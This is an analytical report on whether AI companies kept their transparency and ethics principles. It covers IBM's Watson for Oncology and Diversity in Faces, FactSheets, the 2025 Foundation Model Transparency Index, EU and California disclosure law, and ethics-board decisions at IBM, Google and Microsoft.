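IBM called the story "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. It also said that it had released 11 software updates in the previous year, some adding national guidelines.

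Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation had come up in testing and that no real patient had received it. It added that the treating doctor always makes the decision. The slides do not mention any harm to patients. This is a serious answer to the charge that Watson was dangerous, since testing is meant to find bad advice. But it doesn't answer the charge that IBM misdescribed the training data, which would be true even if every recommendation had been perfect.

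The hospital also defended the invented cases. It had used historical patients in 2014, but standards of care change so quickly that old records can teach outdated treatments. IBM decided that invented cases modelled on the hospital's patients were more suitable. That may have been a sound choice, but Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor, said he would want some validation that the cases were representative. IBM could have given its customers this explanation from the start, and they could have asked for the validation Chen wanted.

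IBM kept its promise to say when AI was in use, which the Watson name made easy. It partly kept its promise about expertise by advertising Memorial Sloan Kettering's role in its press releases. But the hospital's name implied the combined judgment of its staff, and Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford, objected that customers were getting the consensus of a small subset of them.

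IBM broke its promise about data sources. The wording on its website might be barely defensible, given the historical cases from 2014, but Kelly's claim that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data is not. Client ownership doesn't justify the lack of disclosure either, because invented patients have no privacy to protect and IBM could have described the cases without handing them over. IBM's account of the method was also misleading. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, said that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias from the hospital's involvement, but a few doctors' preferences determined the advice. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

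Watson also explained individual recommendations poorly, though IBM had not yet promised in writing to explain them. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, told the reporters that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had. Kang could not find out why. At Davos, Rometty had offered Watson's list of sources as proof that it was not a black box, but Watson looked up those studies to accompany its advice, and they did not show how it had reached that advice.

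### Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released a dataset called Diversity in Faces, and this time it was open about the source. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) set out to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. Existing photo collections were badly skewed. In the widely used Labeled Faces in the Wild, about 77 percent of the faces were male and 81 percent had lighter skin. A system trained mostly on male and lighter-skinned faces is likely to make more mistakes with other faces.

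The researchers started with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which its owner, Yahoo, had released publicly in 2014. They kept only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them without paying. Software then found the faces and discarded those that were too small or turned too far from the camera, leaving about 970,000 images. For each one, IBM recorded measurements under ten headings, such as the distances between facial features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

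The paper's disclosure of data sources and methods is excellent. Merler and colleagues name the collection, describe each filter and give formulas for many of the measurements. They also acknowledge that Flickr's users are not a balanced sample of the world's population. Researchers could learn far more about this dataset than hospitals could about Watson for Oncology.

The people in the photographs learned about IBM's dataset from the news. In March 2019, NBC News published Solon's investigation, *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*. IBM had refused to give NBC the dataset because it was only for academic and corporate research groups, so NBC got a copy from a source and contacted some of the photographers. Greg Peverill-Conti, who had more than 700 pictures in the dataset, said none of the people he had photographed knew about it. NBC also built a tool that let Flickr users search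 for their own names. CBS News reported that one of them, Jessamyn West, found her photograph of a school friend's family.

IBM said it would remove pictures on request. Photographers had to email links to the pictures, but IBM had not published a list of what the dataset contained. Robitzki reports in *Finders Keepers* that IBM deleted only four of one photographer's more than 1,000 pictures.

Some of the criticism was unfair. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019) objected to NBC's headline, which said the photographs had been "scraped without consent", and pointed out that they were licensed. IBM also told Axios, in *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), that it was using them for research and not commercially. But a Creative Commons licence gives only the photographer's permission, and a photographer can't consent to having someone else's face measured.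 The steps Merler and colleagues describe do not include asking the people in the pictures for consent.

The possible uses of fairer facial recognition also gave some reason to worry. Solon reported that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, IBM had sold New York's police a system that could search camera footage for people with particular skin tones. IBM replied that its systems were not inherently discriminatory and that it would not take part in racial profiling.

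### What IBM would not disclose

The most damaging part of NBC's story for the transparency principle concerned a different product, Watson Visual Recognition, which IBM was then selling. It could estimate people's age and gender and, if a client supplied suitable training data, identify individuals. (IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition the following year.) Solon asked what data IBM had used to train its commercial face recognition, and reminded the company that its own blog post had described Watson as transparent about its training data.

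IBM answered that the data came "from various sources", which it would not disclose publicly in order to "protect our insights and intellectual property".

If IBM owed the public an account of its training data, as its own argument about public trust suggests, it clearly broke its promise by citing "various sources" without naming any. IBM may have told its clients more in private, but that would fulfil the promise only on the narrowest interpretation. With the word "our", IBM was also invoking its own intellectual property, although the principle protects its clients' intellectual property.

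IBM was therefore most open about a free research dataset and least open about a product it sold. This is understandable, because a competitor could copy a good list of sources. But for the disclosure principle to make a difference here, IBM would have had to give up some commercial advantage.

### The lawsuits

Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to get a person's informed written consent before collecting identifiers such as fingerprints or scans of face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a dataset included 10,000 people from Illinois, with one violation each, a company could owe $10 million to $50 million.

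Steven Vance, an Illinois resident who had uploaded a family photograph to Flickr in 2008, sued IBM in January 2020. Tim Janecyk, who had uploaded a picture of himself, was also a plaintiff. IBM asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the law excludes photographs. Judge Kocoras (2020), in *Vance v. IBM*, rejected that argument. He agreed with earlier courts that the law covers measurements of a face whether a company takes them from the person or from a picture.

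The judge dismissed two of the seven claims. One was that IBM had no public schedule for destroying the data. He thought this had not injured the plaintiffs concretely enough for a federal court to hear the claim. The other was a request for an injunction, which is a remedy, not a claim. The remaining five could go ahead, including the claims that IBM had collected, sold and shared biometric data without consent. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that IBM had broken the law.

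No court decided that, because the parties ended the case by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Vance and Janecyk had also sued companies that obtained the dataset. Microsoft and Amazon won because the relevant events had not happened mainly in Illinois and their employees had not used the dataset to improve their own facial recognition. A court dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but a judge later let a revised version proceed. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025).

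### Who counts as a creator

IBM's second list of principles has the heading "Data and insights belong to their creator", but the text underneath is narrower. It begins "IBM clients' data is their data", and the commitments that follow are to clients. Flickr's photographers, who had created their pictures, might reasonably have thought the heading applied to them.

IBM gave its clients much more control over their data than it gave the photographers or the people in their pictures. It promises not to use a client's data unless the client agrees, and then only for the purposes in the contract. The photographers had given a general permission years earlier, for any reuse their licence allowed, and IBM gave them an email address to contact only after it had used their pictures. The people they photographed had given no permission. Using these pictures did not break IBM's promise to clients.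 IBM's commitments amount to terms of service for its customers, although the word "creator" makes them sound like a principle about everyone's rights in data.

The client-ownership clause had little to do with either dispute. IBM could keep quiet about the invented cancer cases without it, and relied on its own intellectual property to keep quiet about the face data. The clause protected clients' records, which a contract could have done anyway, but did nothing for patients or the people in the photographs.

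### FactSheets

IBM's researchers had meanwhile designed a procedure that could have prevented much of this. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed that every AI service come with a document stating the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. They took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets a standard, often after doing its own tests.

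Suppliers would fill in the sheets themselves, voluntarily at first. Arnold and colleagues recognised that suppliers might choose tests that made their services look good, so they proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to repeat them. They thought compulsory checks by outsiders might stifle a young industry, although they noted that American law already requires independent laboratories to test children's products.

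IBM made a FactSheet for its Audio Classifier, a model that identifies sounds in a recording. The first version came from interviews with the data scientists who built the model, according to the OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023). The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies, reproduces much of the sheet in its own form for vendors, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, where it appears under a fictitious company's name.

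| Item | Entry for the Audio Classifier |
|---|---|
| Input and output | A ten-second clip; the five likeliest kinds of sound, with probabilities |
| Training data | AudioSet, a collection from Google |
| Test data | Part of the same collection |
| Performance | Mean average precision 0.357; area under the curve 0.968 |
| Bias | Mostly voices and music; nobody has evaluated the effect |
| Poor conditions | More than two kinds of sound, or a noisy recording |
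| Explanation | Largely a black box |

The two performance scores show why Arnold and colleagues did not want suppliers to choose their own measures. A supplier that reported only the higher score would mislead most readers, even though the number is accurate. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a clip that contains a certain sound, such as a siren, than to one that doesn't, and 0.968 is very good. Mean average precision depends on how many false alarms are mixed in with the true sirens near the top of the model's ranking, and 0.357 is much weaker. Because most clips contain no siren, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

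The entries on bias and explanation are just as valuable, because the builders use them to admit what they don't know. A similar sheet for Watson for Oncology, perhaps a page long, would have had to list the 106 invented ovarian cancer cases and the one or two doctors behind the advice. Its entry on poor conditions might have included a warning for hospitals in countries with different treatment guidelines.

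### How widely people adopted them

*A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that, three years after the proposal, IBM's researchers had made sheets for nearly two dozen models. The examples include translation, weather forecasting and crop yields, but no medical product. Three IBM teams trying out the method liked it and called for wider use, but a complete sheet took up to 24 working hours, with about half of that time spent getting feedback from readers and revising the text.

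That is little to spend on a product that helps to choose cancer treatments, so it can hardly explain why there were so few. A harder problem was that one form did not suit everyone, because regulators and programmers need different facts. In some regulated industries, Richards and colleagues expected sheets of a hundred pages or more. They recommended a separate template for each kind of reader.

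This made the sheets more useful and less public. In the paper's main example, the reader is a colleague who checks a model before the company puts it into use. According to the paper, the method would work equally well for a loan applicant or a regulator, but a company has to decide to write for those people. IBM also sells software based on the idea, which helps other companies track their own models from training to use. A client could fill in every field without showing the result to anyone outside the company. IBM later disclosed much more about Granite, its family of language models.

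The clearest adoption of IBM's form outside the company was by buyers. The GovAI Coalition describes its own form as "heavily inspired" by IBM's, and Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* is closely based on the same form. The coalition asks vendors what data they used for training, whether they obtained all of it legally and whether they are fully licensed to use it. It also asks whether an independent party has studied the system's accuracy and bias, and whether the city of San José can see the results.

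A public agency that asks these questions before it signs a contract has more power than a reader of IBM's principles, because it can buy from someone else if the answers are poor. Vendors can still give vague answers. The coalition puts completed forms in a vendor registry and says only that it may make them public, so the residents these systems affect may not get to read them.

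## How much AI developers now disclose about training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023, is the fullest public record of what AI developers disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that companies adapt to many tasks. IBM came first by a wide margin in the latest edition, from December 2025. Less than seven years earlier, it had refused to say what data its commercial face recognition system was trained on.

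### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each specified fact a company had disclosed about its flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it. Twenty of the 100 concern training data. For example, a company gets the point for licensed data if it names its five largest sources.

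In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies each to write a report that answered every question. Seven did, including IBM, Google and OpenAI. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, and used an AI agent to find information they had missed. They left out the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which had declined to take part.

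Two researchers judged each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies then saw their scores and could object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The researchers scored what companies said and did not inspect the data. They also gave a company the point for a practice if it clearly said it didn't do it.

### The scores on training data

The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM's total rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the three editions, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The table gives each company's total and its points for how it acquired its training data and for the data's properties: size, languages, subjects, whether any outsider has access, and whether others could replicate it.

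| Company | Total (of 100) | Acquiring data (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | Both |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | Both |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | Consumers |
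| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | Both |

The 12 companies other than IBM averaged three of the 12 points for data acquisition. Only four of them earned any points for data properties, and three of those four disclosed only how much data they had used.

### What IBM disclosed about Granite

The IBM model scored was Granite 3.3, which the company sells to businesses and also lets anyone download. The *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), contains the company's answers. IBM names the largest public datasets it used, such as FineWeb and StarCoderdata, and the program it uses to collect web pages. It licensed data from OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. It estimates that 80 percent of the non-code text is in English and that 40 percent of the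 data is about finance and business.

No other company named its licensed sources, let an outside body such as an auditor see the data, or described the data well enough for others to replicate it. IBM also named the models that generated its synthetic training examples. Some of these were Mistral's and Microsoft's rather than its own, so part of the "expertise" covered by IBM's 2017 principle came from other companies' AI. For Granite, IBM kept its promise to make clear the major sources of its data and did so publicly, which it had not done for Watson for Oncology.

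IBM's perfect data score is a little less impressive given that five of its 12 points for acquiring data are for things it said it didn't do, namely train on customers' prompts or pay people to create new data. The answer about prompts fits its promise on client data, but the answer about paying people, which earned three points, is harder to assess. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes working with one outside firm to collect safety data and with another to get more varied examples. IBM used some of this work for small add-ons to Granite, so its answer may be right for the model that the researchers scored.

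IBM's list of datasets also appears in a paper on Granite 3.0, an earlier version, and includes IBM's own collections, which outsiders can't get. IBM, like every other company, did not disclose how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure the model. A model trained on the test questions will get scores that overstate its ability.

### Did disclosure really decline?

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores average less than 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of five or six points compared with 17 in the headline figures. This smaller drop still includes the effect of the harder indicators.

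Scores also depend on who writes the report. Every company scored in 2024 had written its own. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of companies agreed to do so that year, and 30 percent did in 2025. Reports by companies score about twice as high as those by the researchers, partly because companies can include information they have never published. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 after it stopped writing its own report, but it had also switched to a flagship model that nobody could download.

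Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI no longer named the company whose computers it used. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives better evidence of the trend because it scores every release on the same 24 indicators, all from the Index. It covers 41 releases of models that anyone can download. In 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and gave the share of training data from each. Its later reports describe the data only in broader terms. The study leaves out models that companies keep on their own servers, such as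 OpenAI's main ones, so it can't show whether their scores followed the same trend.

Developers of downloadable models don't disclose much about their training data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable models, none of which came with the data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The same industry can score much higher on a different set of questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation the EU's AI Act requires. The 39 models it tested averaged 64 percent on these questions.

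### Why IBM came first

Among the companies whose early lists of principles promised some kind of openness, IBM was unusual in promising to name its major data sources, and it now discloses the most about its data. IBM's researchers say transparency guided their work on Granite from the start, for ethical as much as business reasons. This is some evidence that the principle affected what IBM did.

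Other companies' principles predict very little about what they disclose. Microsoft, whose principles include transparency, declined to take part in the Index. Google, whose principles offered "relevant explanations", earned four of the 12 points on data acquisition. Neither company had promised to name its data sources, so neither broke a promise. If principles do affect disclosure, perhaps only specific ones do, but IBM is the only example.

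IBM's principle on data sources also can't explain the rise in its score by itself. The wording has hardly changed since 2017, yet the company kept its face data secret in 2019, scored 64 in 2024 and scored 95 a year later. Part of the rise came from effort on the report. The researchers supplied example answers for the first time in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow their format. The Index also offered public recognition, which IBM now uses in its marketing. Law is a weaker explanation, because IBM wrote the report before the EU's disclosure duty applied, although it knew the duty was coming.

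IBM's customer base explains more of its openness. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses had an average transparency score of 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds Granite into its own software takes on some of the model's legal risks, so it has reason to ask what data the model was trained on. IBM also promises to protect customers on its watsonx platform against copyright claims over its models, which would be risky if it didn't know what was in its data. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, described the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". But having business customers doesn't guarantee disclosure. Amazon has them and scored only 39, and another company that declined to take part said this type of transparency was inappropriate for a company focused on business customers.

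IBM may also have less to hide. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model, so its training methods are worth less to a rival. Nemko Digital, a certification business, describes transparency as IBM's "big bet" and says the company does not claim to beat other labs on quality. By contrast, the five companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, all scored between 31 and 46. Being behind the leading developers does not by itself make a company transparent, since Mistral was not in the lead and scored 18.

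Selling mainly to businesses and being outside the Forum explain the ranking better together than separately. The only three companies that fit both descriptions, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, took the top three places. With 13 companies this could be luck, but it accounts for most of IBM's lead without reference to principles. It doesn't account for the 23-point gap between IBM and Writer. The principle may have helped there, perhaps by giving IBM's researchers an argument when colleagues wanted to withhold information, but a more diligent report would have had the same effect.

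Disclosing Granite's training data helps IBM sell the model, so it is weak evidence that IBM would follow its transparency principle when doing so could hurt its business. IBM would provide much stronger evidence if it named the sources of a model that competitors wanted to copy, or whose data might get it sued.

### Why other developers withhold

Lawsuits are probably the strongest reason developers keep their training data secret. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copying their work, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A list of sources would show other rights holders whether they have a claim. Secrecy makes sense for the developer, but the public has an interest in disclosure, because people can't enforce their rights against a company if they don't know it used their work.

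Developers more often mention competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it keeps the information private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". IBM had given almost the same reason in 2019. Google argued more specifically that rivals could work out its approach by combining figures on computing power and model size with a summary of the data. This is a plausible reason to withhold a detailed recipe, but a less convincing one to withhold the names of a few suppliers, unless a supplier is itself the secret.

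Google also cited security. If attackers know which websites a developer collects, they can plant text there to corrupt the next model, an attack called data poisoning. The risk is real for sites that anyone can edit, but much smaller for a licensed archive or a fixed dataset the developer has already downloaded.

Some developers may not know what is in their training data. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California’s AB 2013* (2025) notes that models often include data of unclear origin, and that a company building on somebody else's dataset may have no practical way to check its licences or find personal information in it. IBM avoided much of this problem by recording where its documents came from as it collected them. It would be expensive for a developer to reconstruct such records later.

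### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The summary must include the types of data and whether copyright protects any of it, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it or fine companies for breaking it until 2 August 2026.

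California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have made available to the public since January 2022 (Goodwin, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). The summary has 12 categories, including the sources or owners of the data, its intellectual-property status and whether it contains personal information. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal suggest in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) that any enforcement might come through the state's general unfair competition law.

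xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 three days before it took effect, arguing that it violates the US Constitution (Goodwin (2026) summarises the complaint). A federal judge refused to block the law in the meantime. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

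Neither summary has to list individual works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok learned from her drawings. She may find a dataset and when xAI collected it, but she would then have to search it herself. Another California bill, AB 412, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist. That seems right for ordinary web pages, most of which have no record of who owns them, but the objection doesn't apply to naming datasets and suppliers.

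A different complaint, from Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), is that a summary of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices and reasoning that shaped it. For example, a summary could fairly have described Watson for Oncology's training data as "cases from a leading cancer hospital" without revealing that doctors had invented the patients.

### What companies published in 2026

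Leading developers mostly ignored the EU duty for its first seven months. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They reviewed five summaries, mostly from small open-source developers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed their review. They argued that if small teams could comply, well-funded companies could too.

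By early December the same research group had found 80 summaries. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades them for transparency and usefulness. The best grades went mainly to small or publicly funded developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each got a C or C+ for transparency and between a D+ and a C for usefulness.

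Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero for data acquisition in the 2025 Index, but a year later each had published a summary. Midjourney's received a D, though the company had previously disclosed nothing. The duty to publish already existed in March, but the Commission could not punish companies for ignoring it until August. Some developers may have needed more time, but the threat of fines is the more likely explanation. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time and demanded information from major developers, including on copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

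The lab found no summary from IBM. Its list of 46 models with missing summaries includes four versions of Granite, from 4.0 H to 4.2, and two models from Writer, which came second in the Index. The lab calls the list preliminary and says finding the summaries was its hardest task, so IBM may have published them somewhere obscure. If it hasn't, the omission would be odd whatever explains IBM's lead in the Index, because IBM had most of the information ready for Granite 3.3 and its business customers in Europe would presumably want it. It would also show that a high score for one model guarantees little about the next.

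OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Neither statement mentions training data, and both are vaguer than what IBM wrote in 2017. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that both companies could immediately be more transparent by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model.

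### Google's paragraph beside IBM's promise

Google described the training data of Gemini 3 Pro in the model card, a short document that comes with the model. According to the description, the data includes users' interactions with the model, synthetic data, and datasets that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations" or gets from its workforce. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, quotes part of the description and objects that Google ignored the EU template.

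These entries would not satisfy IBM's 2017 promise about major sources, because they list only kinds of data, and almost any large technology company could publish the same words. A reader can't tell which businesses sold Google data, or what its employees taught the model. Google has since published a formal EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro, which the AI Accountability Lab gave a C+ and a C. IBM's answers on Granite 3.3 do satisfy the promise. They name Webhose, so a publisher that wonders whether Webhose passed its articles to IBM at least knows whom to ask.

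## Products that were refused, restricted or withdrawn

A company usually loses money when it refuses a contract or withdraws a product. These decisions are therefore better evidence than disclosures that its principles affect what it does, since a company that names its data suppliers can still sell the product. IBM, Google and Microsoft all have internal ethics boards that make some of these decisions. Most of what outsiders know about the boards' vetoes comes from interviews the companies' AI ethics chiefs gave for Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* in September 2021.

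### How an ethics board handles a case

If an IBM sales team wants to build a system that ranks job applicants for a client, the proposal first goes to an "AI Ethics Focal Point", someone in the same business unit with training in AI ethics. According to IBM (2024), the focal point looks at the system's data, who would use it and where, and whether anyone could put it to a harmful use IBM did not intend. The focal point can let the project go ahead with conditions or send it to the AI Ethics Board.

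The board consisted of about 20 department leaders in 2021. It has "decision-making authority", according to Dobrin and Montgomery, then IBM's chief AI officer and the board's co-chair. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the company accepts. IBM doesn't say whether this committee can reverse the board's decisions, but executives this senior probably can.

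Microsoft requires a "Sensitive Uses" review if a project's foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives an example of each: a system that decides who gets healthcare first, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public spaces that could interfere with the right to assemble.

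| | IBM | Google Cloud (2021) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A focal point passes the case on | A possible deal or a sensitive product | One of the three triggers |
| Who reviews it | About 20 department leaders | For deals, about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering |
| Who is above them | Policy Advisory Committee | A company-wide council of over a dozen top executives and engineers | A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer |
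| What the public sees | A description of the process | What staff told Reuters | Numbers of cases and a few case studies |

All of these people work for the company that wants the sale. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that a transparent and independent committee might be better than any other solution, but he didn't think it was realistic. IBM makes the results of its board's reviews available to all its employees, but not to the public (IBM, 2023).

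### Google Cloud and credit scoring

In September 2020 Google Cloud considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and already had banks such as HSBC and Deutsche Bank as clients. In October its deal-review committee, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. A credit-scoring system has to learn from past lending, so the committee thought it might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

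The committee had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company, according to a longer version of the Reuters story in Claims Journal. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member who managed responsible AI at Google Cloud, and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general rule. So the committee told staff to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve its concerns about bias.

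Google's refusal to take on AI credit-scoring work is the best evidence from these years that a principle changed a product decision. The company had promised in 2018 to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and two years later it turned down business it wanted for that reason. The law could instead explain the refusal, since American lenders may not discriminate and a biased system could have got Google's clients into trouble, but other companies were selling AI credit scoring under the same laws.

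The committee told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit scoring products someday, once research on bias had advanced enough. Even then, Google would have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

### Reading emotions from faces

Google's company-wide council decided in 2020 to hold back new services that read emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial expression with different feelings. A second Cloud committee, called Iced Tea, then reviewed a service that Google had launched in 2015, which sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked 13 more emotions that Google had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. It was also considering whether to replace the service with one that would describe only visible movements, such as a frown, without guessing what the person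 felt.

Google gave up less here than on credit scoring, because the blocked emotion labels were additions to an existing service. The original four labels remained available during the review, even though the objection about culture applies to them too. A company with no ethical principles might also have dropped the new labels if it thought they would often be wrong.

Microsoft went further in June 2022 and withdrew features that customers were already using. It stopped giving new customers access to the parts of its face-analysis service meant to infer emotions or estimate attributes such as age and gender, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Its reasons included privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. It made an exception for accessibility tools, such as its own app that describes the world to blind people.

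Microsoft announced the withdrawal together with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that turn its principles into requirements for product teams. The timing makes it more plausible that the principles contributed. But the year before, the European Commission had proposed an AI law that would impose special duties on emotion recognition, so Microsoft also had a legal reason to reconsider the product. It is unclear how much revenue Microsoft lost.

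### Imitating voices

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice can reproduce a person's voice from a short recording. It could help people with impaired speech, but it could also be used to fake a politician's statements. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, the company's president, before allowing its full release in February 2021. Microsoft has to verify that the speaker has agreed, and a team that includes people trained in its AI policy must approve each purchase.

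Two years is a long delay for a software product, and the approval process probably puts off some buyers. The conditions also address the main danger directly. But a company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits would also have good reason to ask for consent before copying someone's voice, so the principles deserve only part of the credit. Microsoft's restrictions now do little to protect anyone from imitation because other companies have since made voice cloning widely available.

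### IBM and the fever cameras

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings, and IBM's AI Ethics Board declined. Christina Montgomery, the board's co-chair, told Reuters that the board thought manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy, because nobody would keep their photographs in an AI database. This seems sensible, since a guard with a thermometer can do much the same job.

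What IBM gave up is less clear. Reuters wrote that IBM announced the end of its face recognition service six months later, but the announcement came in June 2020, about three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. IBM also said it had taken months to reach the decision to end the service. The board may therefore have turned down a customer for a product that IBM was already planning to drop.

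### IBM leaves facial recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress about racial justice. The commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Krishna made proposals on police misconduct and job training, and between them announced that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He added that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, human rights violations or any purpose that conflicted with its Principles of Trust and Transparency.

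Krishna's announcement covered only "general purpose" software, which left IBM free to build a system for a particular client, and only "IBM facial recognition", which left it free to install another company's software. The trade publication DCD asked IBM at the time what "general purpose" meant and whether the company would still sell custom systems, according to DCD's *IBM stops selling general purpose facial recognition tools*. IBM said it would no longer market, sell or update the products but would support existing clients as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020).

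The decision passes the timing test, and Krishna cited the principles by name. He treated them as a limit on what IBM would sell, which they had not been before.

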